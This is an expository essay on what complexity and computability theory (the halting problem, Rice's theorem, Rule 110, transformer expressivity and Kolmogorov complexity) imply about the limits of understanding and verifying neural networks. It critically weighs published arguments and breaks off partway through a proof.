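# What complexity theory proves about the limits of understanding computed systems

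## What it means for a limited mind to understand a computation

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. It grew out of computability theory, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel founded in the 1930s. Computability theory classifies problems by whether any procedure can solve them. The philosopher Michael Cuffaro writes in *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity* that computability theory concerns what we can compute in principle, while complexity theory concerns our practical limits. Some writers now use theorems from both fields to argue that people cannot understand certain systems they have built, especially large neural networks.

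A computed system is anything whose behaviour follows entirely from a program, a Boolean circuit or a neural network with given weights. Examples include a pocket calculator and a language model running on a chip. A bounded agent is a reasoner with limited time, memory and room for text, such as a person, a team of engineers or another machine. An agent without those limits could understand any system with finitely many inputs, in a minimal sense, by running it on every input and recording the results in a table, so the limits on understanding such systems come from limited resources.

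### A neural network as a Boolean circuit

Many of the theorems concern Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turn input bits into output bits. A neural network looks like a different sort of object. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, show with a small case how little separates the two. Their unit has three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 exactly when

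1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B alone is enough to reach the threshold, but if C is 1, both are needed. So the unit computes "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)", a formula without weights. If we convert every unit this way and connect the resulting blocks of gates as the units are connected in the network, we get a Boolean circuit for the whole network.

Most networks pass fractional numbers between units, not single bits, but a computer stores those numbers with finite precision. *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how hardware designers round the numbers to a finite set of values, then replace each operation with a block of gates that works on their bits. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) gives translations in both directions for networks with floating-point numbers, including recurrent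 networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs, with reasonable growth in size and running time. Translating networks into circuits makes every method of circuit analysis available for networks, and because circuits can also be translated into networks, a question that is hard for circuits in general is also hard for networks in general.

With coarse rounding the circuit can even be very shallow. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) contains a proof of this for units whose weights and threshold are whole multiples, from 0 up to some constant W, of one fixed fraction. Each active input with a nonzero weight adds at least one step towards a threshold of at most W steps, so W such inputs are enough to reach it. Two layers of gates can therefore compute the unit's output by checking for a group of at most W active inputs that reaches the threshold. The number of groups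 grows like m^W for m inputs, which is polynomial, but with 1,000 inputs and W = 8 it is about 10^19.

### How the cost of a question grows

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length n of its input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) contrasts multiplication with factoring in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps by the fastest known method. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, and in 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this as the formal meaning of "feasible". At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30, and that many steps would take about forty trillion years at a billion steps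 a second.

Cobham's further idea, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* sets beside Turing's discovery of uncomputable functions, was that difficulty belongs to the function and not to the machine. The ordinary models of computation can simulate one another with only polynomial overhead, so handing a hard problem to a different conventional computer does not make it easy. (Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems, factoring among them.)

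The harder classes are easiest to understand as questions about a circuit. A circuit with 300 inputs has a table of cases with 2^300 rows, compared with eight for the earlier three-input unit.

The answer to the question "Can the unit output 1 when C = 1?" is yes, because it does so when A = B = C = 1. Finding such an input may require a long search, but anyone who receives it can check it by running the circuit once. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have a certificate like this input, a text that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time.

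The unit outputs 0 on every input where A and B are both 0. Here the asymmetry is reversed, because a single counterexample would refute the claim, while confirming it means ruling out a counterexample on every such input. The class coNP consists of problems whose no-answers have checkable certificates. Most safety claims have this form ("the system never does X"). So does the question of whether a decision stays the same under every change to at most k inputs, which Shi and colleagues prove is as hard as any problem in coNP.

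A question can also combine "there is" and "for every". For example, are there two inputs whose values settle the output whatever the remaining one is? Yes, because A = B = 1 forces the output to 1 for either value of C. But naming the two inputs is not yet a certificate, since someone must still verify the claim for all the remaining cases. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes in which each level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every". NP and coNP are the first level. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, ..." make up one half of the second level, and questions that begin with "for every" and then switch to "there is" make up the other.

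Finally, we can ask how many of the unit's eight inputs make it output 1, and the answer is four. Counting problems like this form the class #P ("sharp P"). Each is at least as hard as the corresponding NP question, because anyone who can count the solutions can also tell whether there are any.

Theorists compare problems by reduction, a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a classic example, which starts with a logical formula made of clauses with three options each, such as "p1 or p2 or p3" and "not p1 or p2 or not p3". Each clause becomes a triangle with one option at each corner, and a line joins every pair of corners that contradict each other, such as p1 and not p1. The formula has a solution exactly when one can pick one corner from each triangle with no two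 picks joined by a line. A fast method for the picking problem would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly, so the picking problem is at least as hard.

Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to the satisfiability of logical formulas. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Nearly all complexity theorists accept the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solutions, but nobody has proved it. Some results about larger classes need no such conjecture. For example, some problems that can be solved in exponential time provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

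These classes all measure the worst case, the input of each size that takes the most resources to solve. The average difficulty over inputs drawn from a stated distribution can be quite different. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a person who must name one factor of a random large number can answer "2" half the time at a glance, though the product of two large primes may be too hard for any computer on Earth to factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists satisfiability among the NP-hard problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time on average or for many instances of practical interest. But Aaronson points out that the discrete logarithm problem, used in cryptography, is as hard on random inputs as on the worst ones.

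### One machine of a fixed size

A statement about growth concerns an infinite family of problems, so it logically implies nothing about a single object such as a trained network. Aaronson illustrates this with chess. Perfect play on an n × n board provably takes more than polynomial time, but on the ordinary 8 × 8 board it takes perhaps 10^60 steps, which is a constant and therefore trivially polynomial. The formal theory by itself thus doesn't explain why someone who knows the rules cannot play perfectly.

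The same gap can make a polynomial-time algorithm useless and an exponential-time one fast. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n^10000 steps is far too slow to run, while the number of steps in an exponential-time algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n grows by only about one per cent as n goes from 0 to 1,000,000.

Aaronson replies that such freak cases are rare enough in practice for growth rates to keep their explanatory force "until proven otherwise". He acknowledges that this is an appeal to experience, and he lists the reasons for that experience among the open questions. His position seems a fair default. A hardness theorem therefore removes the hope of a method that works efficiently on every network of every size, but it doesn't give the number of steps needed for a particular network. Anyone who claims that a particular network is too hard to analyze needs an estimate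 of that number, or evidence that the network resembles the hard cases in its family.

### Four stand-ins for understanding

Formal accounts of knowledge usually assume that an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Much of Aaronson's case that complexity bears on philosophy rests on how poorly this assumption describes any real reasoner. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a person can know the rules without knowing the answer. Similarly, a network's weights determine everything it will do, but a person can have all of them on a disk and know almost nothing about its behaviour. Computability theory cannot explain this ignorance, because every such fact about a finite system is computable.

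Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers carry the same information. Aaronson proposes to treat this sort of knowledge as having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time. He points out that this proposal is incomplete because one question belongs to many families. Whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of the general problem of recognizing composite numbers, which people find hard, and also of the problem "is this number ending in 0 composite?", which anyone can solve. He does not claim to have a full theory of knowledge, but he establishes that two agents with the same information can differ in what they are able to do with it, and that the amount of computation required explains the difference.

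No theorem mentions understanding. Each one concerns some definite task that stands in for it, and four such tasks recur.

- Predicting the output faster than by running the system. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time has a shortcut, n(n+1)/2, and whoever has the formula need not wait for the program.
- Holding a short faithful description, one that agrees with the system's behaviour over a stated set of inputs. "Output 1 if at least two of these hold: A, B, not C" is such a description of the unit above.
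- Answering a definite question about the system, such as which inputs forced a decision or which units a behaviour depends on.
- Checking a claim about the system that somebody else supplies, without having been able to find it.

An agent can manage one of these tasks and fail at another. The factors of 1591 are easy to check but harder to find. A complete lookup table gives every output at once, but it is as long as a description can be. A description can also be short but of little use for computing the output. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, and Aaronson asks why "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" did not break the record. The phrase picks out exactly one number, but nobody had an efficient algorithm that provably produces its digits.

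Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall "computes" chess moves under a suitable labelling of its states. Aaronson answers that the labelling would have to do all the work of computing the moves. His answer suggests that an explanation of a system should take less work to read than the system takes to run. For the same reason, a Boolean circuit equivalent to a network does not amount to an explanation of it. Shi and colleagues note that the circuit they first obtain may be intractable to query, so they recompile it into restricted forms on which queries such as counting take time linear in the form's size. The restricted form may be much larger than the original circuit.

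### The common argument

The arguments from complexity to incomprehensible networks differ in their mathematics and share a skeleton:

1. A theorem: no bounded agent can perform a certain task for every system in some class.
2. A stand-in: understanding a system requires performing that task.
3. A premise about people: they are bounded agents in the theorem's sense, even with their tools.
4. A conclusion about networks: trained networks belong with the hard systems of that class, so people cannot understand them.

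At the first step, the risk lies in the theorem's conditions and seldom in its proof. The theorem may depend on P ≠ NP or a stronger cryptographic assumption, and it may apply only in the worst case or only as inputs grow without limit.

A formal criterion that stands in for understanding can be too strict or too weak. Few people would say that a mechanic fails to understand an engine because she cannot predict its every vibration, and a theorem about exact descriptions proves nothing about approximate ones. A criterion that requires only verification is too weak, because an agent can check a certificate line by line without knowing why the claim is true.

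Aaronson sees excellent reasons to doubt that people can solve NP-complete problems (the hardest problems within NP) efficiently. He stresses that, in our experience, the problems theorists call intractable seem at least as hard for humans as for computers. He allows that people may do well on problems with certain kinds of structure. For example, anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons do not fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon per hole, while large classes of algorithms provably need exponential time to establish this from the corresponding formula. It is also unclear what counts as part of the person, because if pencil and paper do, it is hard to say why a computer should not. How well people actually do on such problems has to be determined by experiment.

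Every Boolean circuit has an equivalent network, but training does not produce every network, so a result that holds for some networks may not hold for the trained ones. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) is a recent example of this difficulty. It describes a "quadrilemma", a conflict among the complexity of an AI's environment, the AI's performance, and the faithfulness and interpretability of an explanation. It measures complexity by the expected Kolmogorov complexity of the right output given the input, which is the average length of the shortest program that turns the input into that output. The paper concedes that this quantity has little hope of being computable in practice, and that the quadrilemma would lose its force if a short program achieved the right input-output relation. The paper presents the claim that no such program will appear as a hypothesis, supported by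 the fact that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived. The theorem may be beyond dispute, but its application to language models rests on this historical observation.

Six kinds of evidence bear on these steps. The first is theorems that need no unproved assumptions, which cover undecidability, computations that nobody can shorten, and the length of descriptions. The second is worst-case hardness results about explaining decisions and isolating parts. The third is results about reading code, which depend on cryptographic assumptions. The fourth is more optimistic conjectures and theorems about checkable explanations and claims. The last two are measurements on trained networks and experiments on people.

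## Undecidability and computations that cannot be shortened

The halting problem is the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case, and the proof goes back to Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A second program, D, could then take the text of any program p, use H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and do the opposite. D would loop forever if H's answer is "halts" and stop if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about D. That makes H's answer wrong, so H cannot exist.

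In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of halting to almost anything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers whether a program prints the word *attack* on some input, but not whether it contains more than a hundred lines, which depends on its text.

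The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces in an appendix, shows that any such method would solve the halting problem. Suppose programs that loop on every input lack the property, and let q be a program that has it. (If looping programs have the property, let q be a program that lacks it, and the argument works with the answers reversed.) To find out whether a program x halts on input w, we write a program M that first runs x on w, discards the result, and then runs q on M's own input. If x halts on w, M behaves exactly like q and so has the property. If x doesn't halt on w, M loops on every input and so lacks the property. Anyone who could tell from M's text whether it has the property could therefore tell whether x halts on w.

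### One program and all programs

Both theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. They do not prevent anyone from understanding a particular program, and a person may well be able to prove whether it halts on a given input. The theorems also do not rule out a checker that can answer "cannot tell", and practical tools for analyzing software work this way.

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram gives some very small examples in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) using Turing machines, abstract computers whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Seventeen two-state machines add 1 to every whole number, and Wolfram generates formal proofs of this by induction. He also found a four-state machine that adds 1 correctly to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Someone who only tested examples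 might well have trusted that machine, whereas the proofs for the two-state machines cover infinitely many inputs.

The halting problem can be undecidable even for a single program. An interpreter, for instance, is universal, meaning that it runs any program it receives as input, so no method can decide for every input whether it will halt. But the engineer who wrote the interpreter may understand every line of it, so someone can understand well how a program works without being able to predict its behavior in this sense.

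For any fixed set of sound axioms, there is a program that runs forever but cannot be proved from those axioms to do so. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by running any program alongside a search for a proof that it never halts, because one of the two would always finish. No such unprovable fact arises for a network with finitely many possible inputs, because checking every input is itself a proof.

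### The same argument with a time limit

Computers and people do not wait forever, so a more realistic task is to decide whether a program halts within t steps. This bounded halting problem is decidable, because one can run the program for t steps and look. The cost depends on how one writes t. A binary number of 100 digits can stand for about 10^30 steps, so the run can take a number of steps exponential in the length of the question. (If one writes t as a row of t tally marks, the question itself is long, and the same run takes only polynomial time.)

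Turing's argument shows that no general method does much better. Let B be any program that solves the bounded problem. Let D be a program that takes a program text of length n and uses B to find out whether that program halts on its own text within 2^n steps. D then runs forever if B answers yes and halts if B answers no. If B needed far fewer than 2^n steps, D, when run on its own text, would get B's answer and could still halt before the limit, so B's answer about D would be wrong. B must therefore take about 2^n steps on some questions whose length is only a few times n.

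Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general form of this result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. In its usual version, if a time limit T(n) grows faster than t(n)·log t(n), then some program can solve a problem within T(n) steps that no program can solve within t(n) steps. T must be a function that a program can compute within T(n) steps. The theorem implies that some exponential-time problems have no polynomial-time solution. It is much closer to a bounded agent's situation than undecidability is, because it applies to programs that always stop. But it, too, concerns a predictor that has to work for every program.

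### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls an individual system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour in many fewer steps of computation than the system itself takes. Most of his examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update together at each step, and each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its neighbours.

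Some of these automata have large shortcuts. Under Rule 90, each cell becomes the XOR of its left and right neighbours, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. After two steps, a cell is the XOR of four earlier values: the cell two places to the left, the cell itself twice, and the cell two places to the right. The cell's own value cancels, so two steps amount to one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. Each time the number of steps doubles again, so does the distance. After 1,024 steps, a cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 1,024 places to either side. Step-by-step simulation fills in a triangle of 1,024² = 1,048,576 cell updates to find that value, while the shortcut takes one XOR.

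Combining jumps covers other numbers of steps. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps are enough, and the answer is the XOR of 64 starting cells. The worst case nearby is 1,023, which is all ones in binary and requires 1,024 starting cells, still about a thousandth of the work of simulation. Wolfram gives similar procedures for automata with repetitive and nested patterns, and finds the outcome of a million steps in 20 steps, one for each binary digit of 1,000,000.

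Rule 110 looks no more complicated than Rule 90, but nobody knows a comparable way to jump ahead in its computation. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes the rule as changing a 0 to 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 to 0 if both its neighbours are 1. The condition on both neighbours destroys the cancellation that makes Rule 90 easy.

Small savings are always available. A cell's value five steps ahead depends on 11 cells, so a table with 2^11 = 2,048 entries gives that value in one lookup. Wolfram argues that the more complicated rule in such a table may not really reduce the effort, and that true reducibility usually has much more dramatic effects. That is reasonable, but it leaves the boundary between small savings and true reducibility vague. Another difficulty is that some computations have no fastest program. Wolfram notes that theorists found such arbitrarily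 reducible computations in the mid-1960s.

### What is proved about Rule 110

Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out the computation of any Turing machine. The machine and its tape are encoded in the middle segment of the starting row, and suitable repeating patterns fill the infinite row on both sides. Some questions about Rule 110 are therefore undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) mentions the question of whether a certain pattern, labelled F, will ever appear, given the middle segment of the starting row. Because universality depends on these specially built starting rows, it implies nothing about a typical row or a row with a single 1.

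Universality alone also doesn't show that prediction requires a lot of computation, because a simulation may be extremely slow. Theorists originally assumed that Rule 110 needs exponential time to simulate a Turing machine. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proved that polynomial time is enough and that predicting t steps of the rule is therefore P-complete. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up by parallel work. If a parallel computer could predict t steps of Rule 110 in time at most some power of log t, with a number of processors polynomial in t, then every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel solution. Most theorists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

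Even if they are right, P-completeness does not rule out shortcuts. It is consistent with a method that takes t^1.5 operations instead of the t² of direct simulation, or a parallel method that takes √t steps. So *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it infers from the universality of Rule 110 that one must simulate each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". Wolfram is more careful, writing that he strongly suspects that irreducibility prevents fast parallel prediction of Rule 110, but that there is no known way to establish this for certain.

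A weaker result can be proved without any conjecture. Rule 110 simulates Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, so a fast general method for deciding whether a given pattern appears within t steps would also solve the bounded halting problem fast. Therefore no such method runs in time polynomial in the length of the question, with t written in binary. This theorem limits the time prediction takes in the worst case over all starting rows.

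Wolfram's case for irreducibility everywhere else rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is universal, and performs sophisticated computations even from simple starting conditions. He supports it with a very large collection of computer experiments, but it is not a theorem. He also reports one class of systems that have shortcuts even though their behaviour doesn't look simple, though he strongly suspects that such systems are very rare. However, failing to find a shortcut in a system does not show that none exists.

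### From programs to AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws on both kinds of result. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) lists Rice's theorem among the impossibility results closely related to its subject, along with Wolfram's irreducibility, stated as the claim that nobody can predict complex behaviours of programs without running them. The paper treats the two alike, although irreducibility is a conjecture. Yampolskiy's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know which move it would make at every turn. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation for certain decisions of an intelligent system that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. The related claim of incomprehensibility is that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

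Under these definitions, an explanation that is accurate in all but a few odd cases counts as a failure. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that the arguments for both claims equate an explanation with a proof. Undecidability limits proofs much more than it limits approximate explanations.

Wolfram's own argument about neural networks is more experimental. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he trained simple grids in which each cell follows one of two cellular-automaton rules. The training changed one cell's rule at random and kept any change that did not make the result worse. One target was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The training produced such patterns, but most were complicated and Wolfram could see no mechanism in them. He could also build a simple solution by hand, by placing a single cell of the second rule in the right spot.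 He concludes that machine learning picks out whatever complicated computations happen to work. In his view, a system that people can understand has to be reducible, so it cannot use the full power of computation, and nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does. He does allow that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility in which people can find laws, though these may not concern anything they care about.

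The experiment is decent evidence that this kind of training does not favour designs that a person would find clear. It is weak evidence for irreducibility, which Wolfram infers from how the patterns look. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* he also asks why anyone would run a program whose behaviour they could completely foresee. But a programmer can know that a sorting program always puts a list in order and still need to run it to sort a particular list. Similarly, one automaton in Wolfram's own essay is meant to turn any block of n cells into a block of 2n. Its interior looks random while it runs, but he proves that it never fails by showing that the boundary of the pattern can never move outward and that the interior can never die out or settle into a cycle before the boundary has consumed it. People can therefore be certain of the property that matters to them even if there is no shortcut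 to the automaton's intermediate states.

Wolfram goes further in remarks quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, saying that no prescriptive set of principles could be enough to constrain AIs, because irreducibility will always produce an unexpected consequence. This seems too strong as a general rule, given the doubling automaton. Whether a safety property is provable depends on the property and the system.

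Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a conclusion like Wolfram's by a different argument. Cheng argues that if readable rules fully described a language model, they would amount to an expert system, a kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s from rules supplied by specialists. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, he concludes that no such rules exist. But the historical record covers only the rule sets that people managed to write, and a vastly longer one might do everything the model does. Cheng also claims that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself. The theorem, however, limits what a formal system can prove, and a program can still contain and print its own complete text.

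### A single pass through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, networks that read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), pass it through a fixed number of layers and produce the next token. One pass always halts after a number of operations that can be calculated in advance. If the length of the text is limited, there are finitely many inputs, so every property of the input-output table is decidable and Rice's theorem does not apply. Theorists have considered scaled-down versions of the theorem for Boolean circuits, but these concern how much computation it takes to decide a property, not whether the property is decidable.

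A single pass is also a limited kind of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarize results that place it in TC0, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that each layer of a transformer computes weighted averages over all positions in the text. Majority gates can do this in a constant number of steps, and the number of layers is also constant. The result assumes that the network stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision for a text of length n, and with a fixed number of bits the class is even weaker.

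If standard conjectures hold, no transformer can decide in a single pass, for inputs of every length, whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. Similar conjectures imply that no transformer can predict t steps of Rule 110 this way either. Nobody has proved these conjectures, and it is not even known whether TC0 equals P.

So the long step-by-step processes that Wolfram has in mind do not fit into one pass. Even if a pass has no shortcut, this hardly hinders an investigator with a copy of the network, who can run the pass in a moment. The lack of a shortcut matters when the run is too long or too dangerous to carry out, or when the question covers more inputs than anyone could try.

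Even weak circuits can be hard to analyze. Satisfiability is NP-hard for formulas made of three-option clauses, and these formulas are circuits with only two layers of gates, not counting negations. The first layer combines the options within each clause, and the second combines the clauses.

### Generated text as working memory

Language models usually produce many tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next pass. Intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers, called a chain of thought, give the network a place to store results and continue from them, which it otherwise lacks. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that t generated tokens are enough to carry out t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved in one step. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up all past movements to get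 the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote.

A transformer's power therefore depends on the length of the chain, as the following results show for inputs of length n and about log n bits of precision.

| Generated tokens | What transformers of fixed depth can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
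| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognize, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

The positive results for chains of linear and polynomial length assume a slightly idealized transformer design, in which attention (the averaging step) weights the chosen positions equally and normalization is a little more flexible than usual. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the softmax attention used in practice can also simulate any Turing machine when the chain is unlimited. Earlier work had obtained similar power by attaching an external memory to a transformer.

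With unlimited chains, the halting problem applies even to a single network. Some fixed set of weights makes a transformer behave like a universal interpreter, and no method can decide for every prompt whether that network will ever produce its stop token. The bounded version also applies, so no general method can predict, for every prompt to such a network, how a chain of t tokens will end with much less work than generating the chain. This limit on predicting long runs of generated text is the most defensible form of the claim that people cannot foresee what a language model will do.

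A deployed model is still finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the longest text a model can take in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,280,000 texts of that length. If the model always picks its most probable token and drops the oldest token when the text reaches this length, it must eventually stop or repeat itself, so its halting is decidable in principle. There are far too many possible texts for this to help in practice, where the bounded halting problem is the better model of the difficulty. If the model also has an external memory that can grow, such as files it writes and later reads, it is no longer finite even in principle.

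All these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them or that the prompts people use lead to computations that cannot be shortened. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

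## Limits on how short a faithful description can be

A short text might describe everything a system does even if no one can predict the system faster than by running it. Whether such a text exists is a question of length, so the theorems about it don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other assumption about running time. The measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object. For example, the string "01" repeated a million times has two million digits, but a one-line program prints it. A program for a function has to return the right output for every input, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a network's input-output function is the length of its shortest completely faithful description.

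This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov independently showed that switching languages adds at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That addition is negligible for a network with billions of bits of weights.

### Most functions have no short description

A function that turns 10 input bits into one output bit can be written as a table of 1,024 bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2^1024 such functions. There are only 2^201 − 1 binary texts of at most 200 bits, and each describes at most one function, so together they describe fewer than one function in 2^823. The same count applies to formulas, flow charts and English sentences encoded in bits, as long as a fixed rule determines which function each one describes.

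Tolerating some mistakes doesn't help much. If a description may be wrong on up to 102 rows, about a tenth of the table, it can stand for at most 2^479 functions, so all the descriptions of at most 200 bits together cover fewer than one function in 2^344. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that for a random function, even a description almost as long as the table must err on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right, because a description that lists the first 90 per cent of the rows and answers 0 on the rest will err on only about 5 per cent of the inputs.

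The typical function in these counts has a table as random as a series of coin flips, unlike the table of a trained network. A network with 300 input bits has a table of 2^300 rows, but its weights may take up only a few billion bits. The weights are therefore already an extremely compressed description of the table, and the open question is whether a much shorter one exists.

A network's size alone does not determine how short a faithful description of it can be. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) constructs networks that carry out simple programs, and measures their description length in a notation that can abbreviate repeated blocks. The description's length depends on the original program's length and number of variables. Those networks are hand-built, but trained ones contain redundancy too. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020)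 mentions a study in which researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent.

### Chaitin's theorem

A theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s limits our ability to prove that a particular network has no short description. Given any sound set of axioms, one can write a program that searches all proofs from those axioms until it finds one of a statement of the form "the complexity of string x is greater than L", and then prints x. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number L, which takes only about log L bits to write down. For large enough L, the program is therefore shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string whose complexity is greater than L, which is a contradiction. So for such L the axioms do not prove any statement of this form, although the counting argument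 shows that these statements are true of almost all long strings.

Nearly the same argument shows that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The length of any program that produces an object is an upper limit on the object's complexity, but lower limits above a certain size cannot be proved for particular objects.

Chaitin interpreted this philosophically, arguing that to comprehend something is to compress it and that a scientific theory is a program shorter than the data it reproduces. On this view, the number of bits in a mathematical theory's axioms limits how much it can account for, and the theory can give no reason for facts beyond that limit. Rao repeats part of this reading when he writes that formal systems cannot produce more bits of theorems than their axioms contain.

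The philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected in 1998 that the limit L doesn't measure how much a theory can account for, because its value depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. One can design a language whose shortest program is the search through proofs from the axioms of set theory. In that language, L is zero for set theory and for every weaker theory of arithmetic, although set theory proves far more. This seems a decisive objection to using L as a measure of a theory's power. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that comprehension is compression, though the idea may have other merits.

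If anything, Chaitin's theorem makes it harder for pessimists to prove that a neural network has no short description. The usual axioms of set theory and a proof checker fit into a program of well under a million bits in an ordinary programming language. So nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular network has no exact description of a million bits, about the length of a short book. This obstacle disappears if the description must run within a fixed time, because one could in principle try all of the roughly 2^1,000,000 short programs. Claims that an existing model is incompressible are therefore conjectures, however plausible.

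### Powerful predictors are complex

Another way to get a lower limit on a system's complexity is to start from what the system can do. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of bits and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

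Every predictor p guesses every bit wrong on some sequence, namely the one in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. A program that generates this sequence only has to contain p and an instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant. Legg shows that predictors of about n + 2·log n bits can do this, so the limit is nearly exact. The argument also applies to measures of complexity that take time or memory into account, because flipping a bit takes almost no extra time or memory.

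Legg's theorem depends heavily on the requirement that a predictor learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, no matter how complex its beginning. One simple program can learn every sequence that repeats a block forever, even if the block is a million patternless bits. A system that predicts English text or protein shapes does not have to succeed on sequences constructed to defeat it, so the theorem does not establish how complex such a system must be.

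Legg also derives a limit similar to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. A proof that a program learns every sequence of complexity up to n would also prove that the program's own complexity is at least about n, and no such proof exists beyond some value of n. He concludes that incompleteness limits the mathematical study of intelligent systems in general. This conclusion is rather broad because the unprovable statements all concern success on every sequence up to some complexity. The argument doesn't rule out, for instance, a proof that a system always puts a list in order.

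### Simpler explanations and their errors

Rao applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations directly. He treats both the model and its explanation as functions, and counts an explanation as interpretable if its complexity is at most some threshold k, which stands for what a human mind can handle. His complexity gap theorem then states that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. The proof takes two steps:

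1. Suppose that the explanation agreed with the model on every input. The two would then be the same function.
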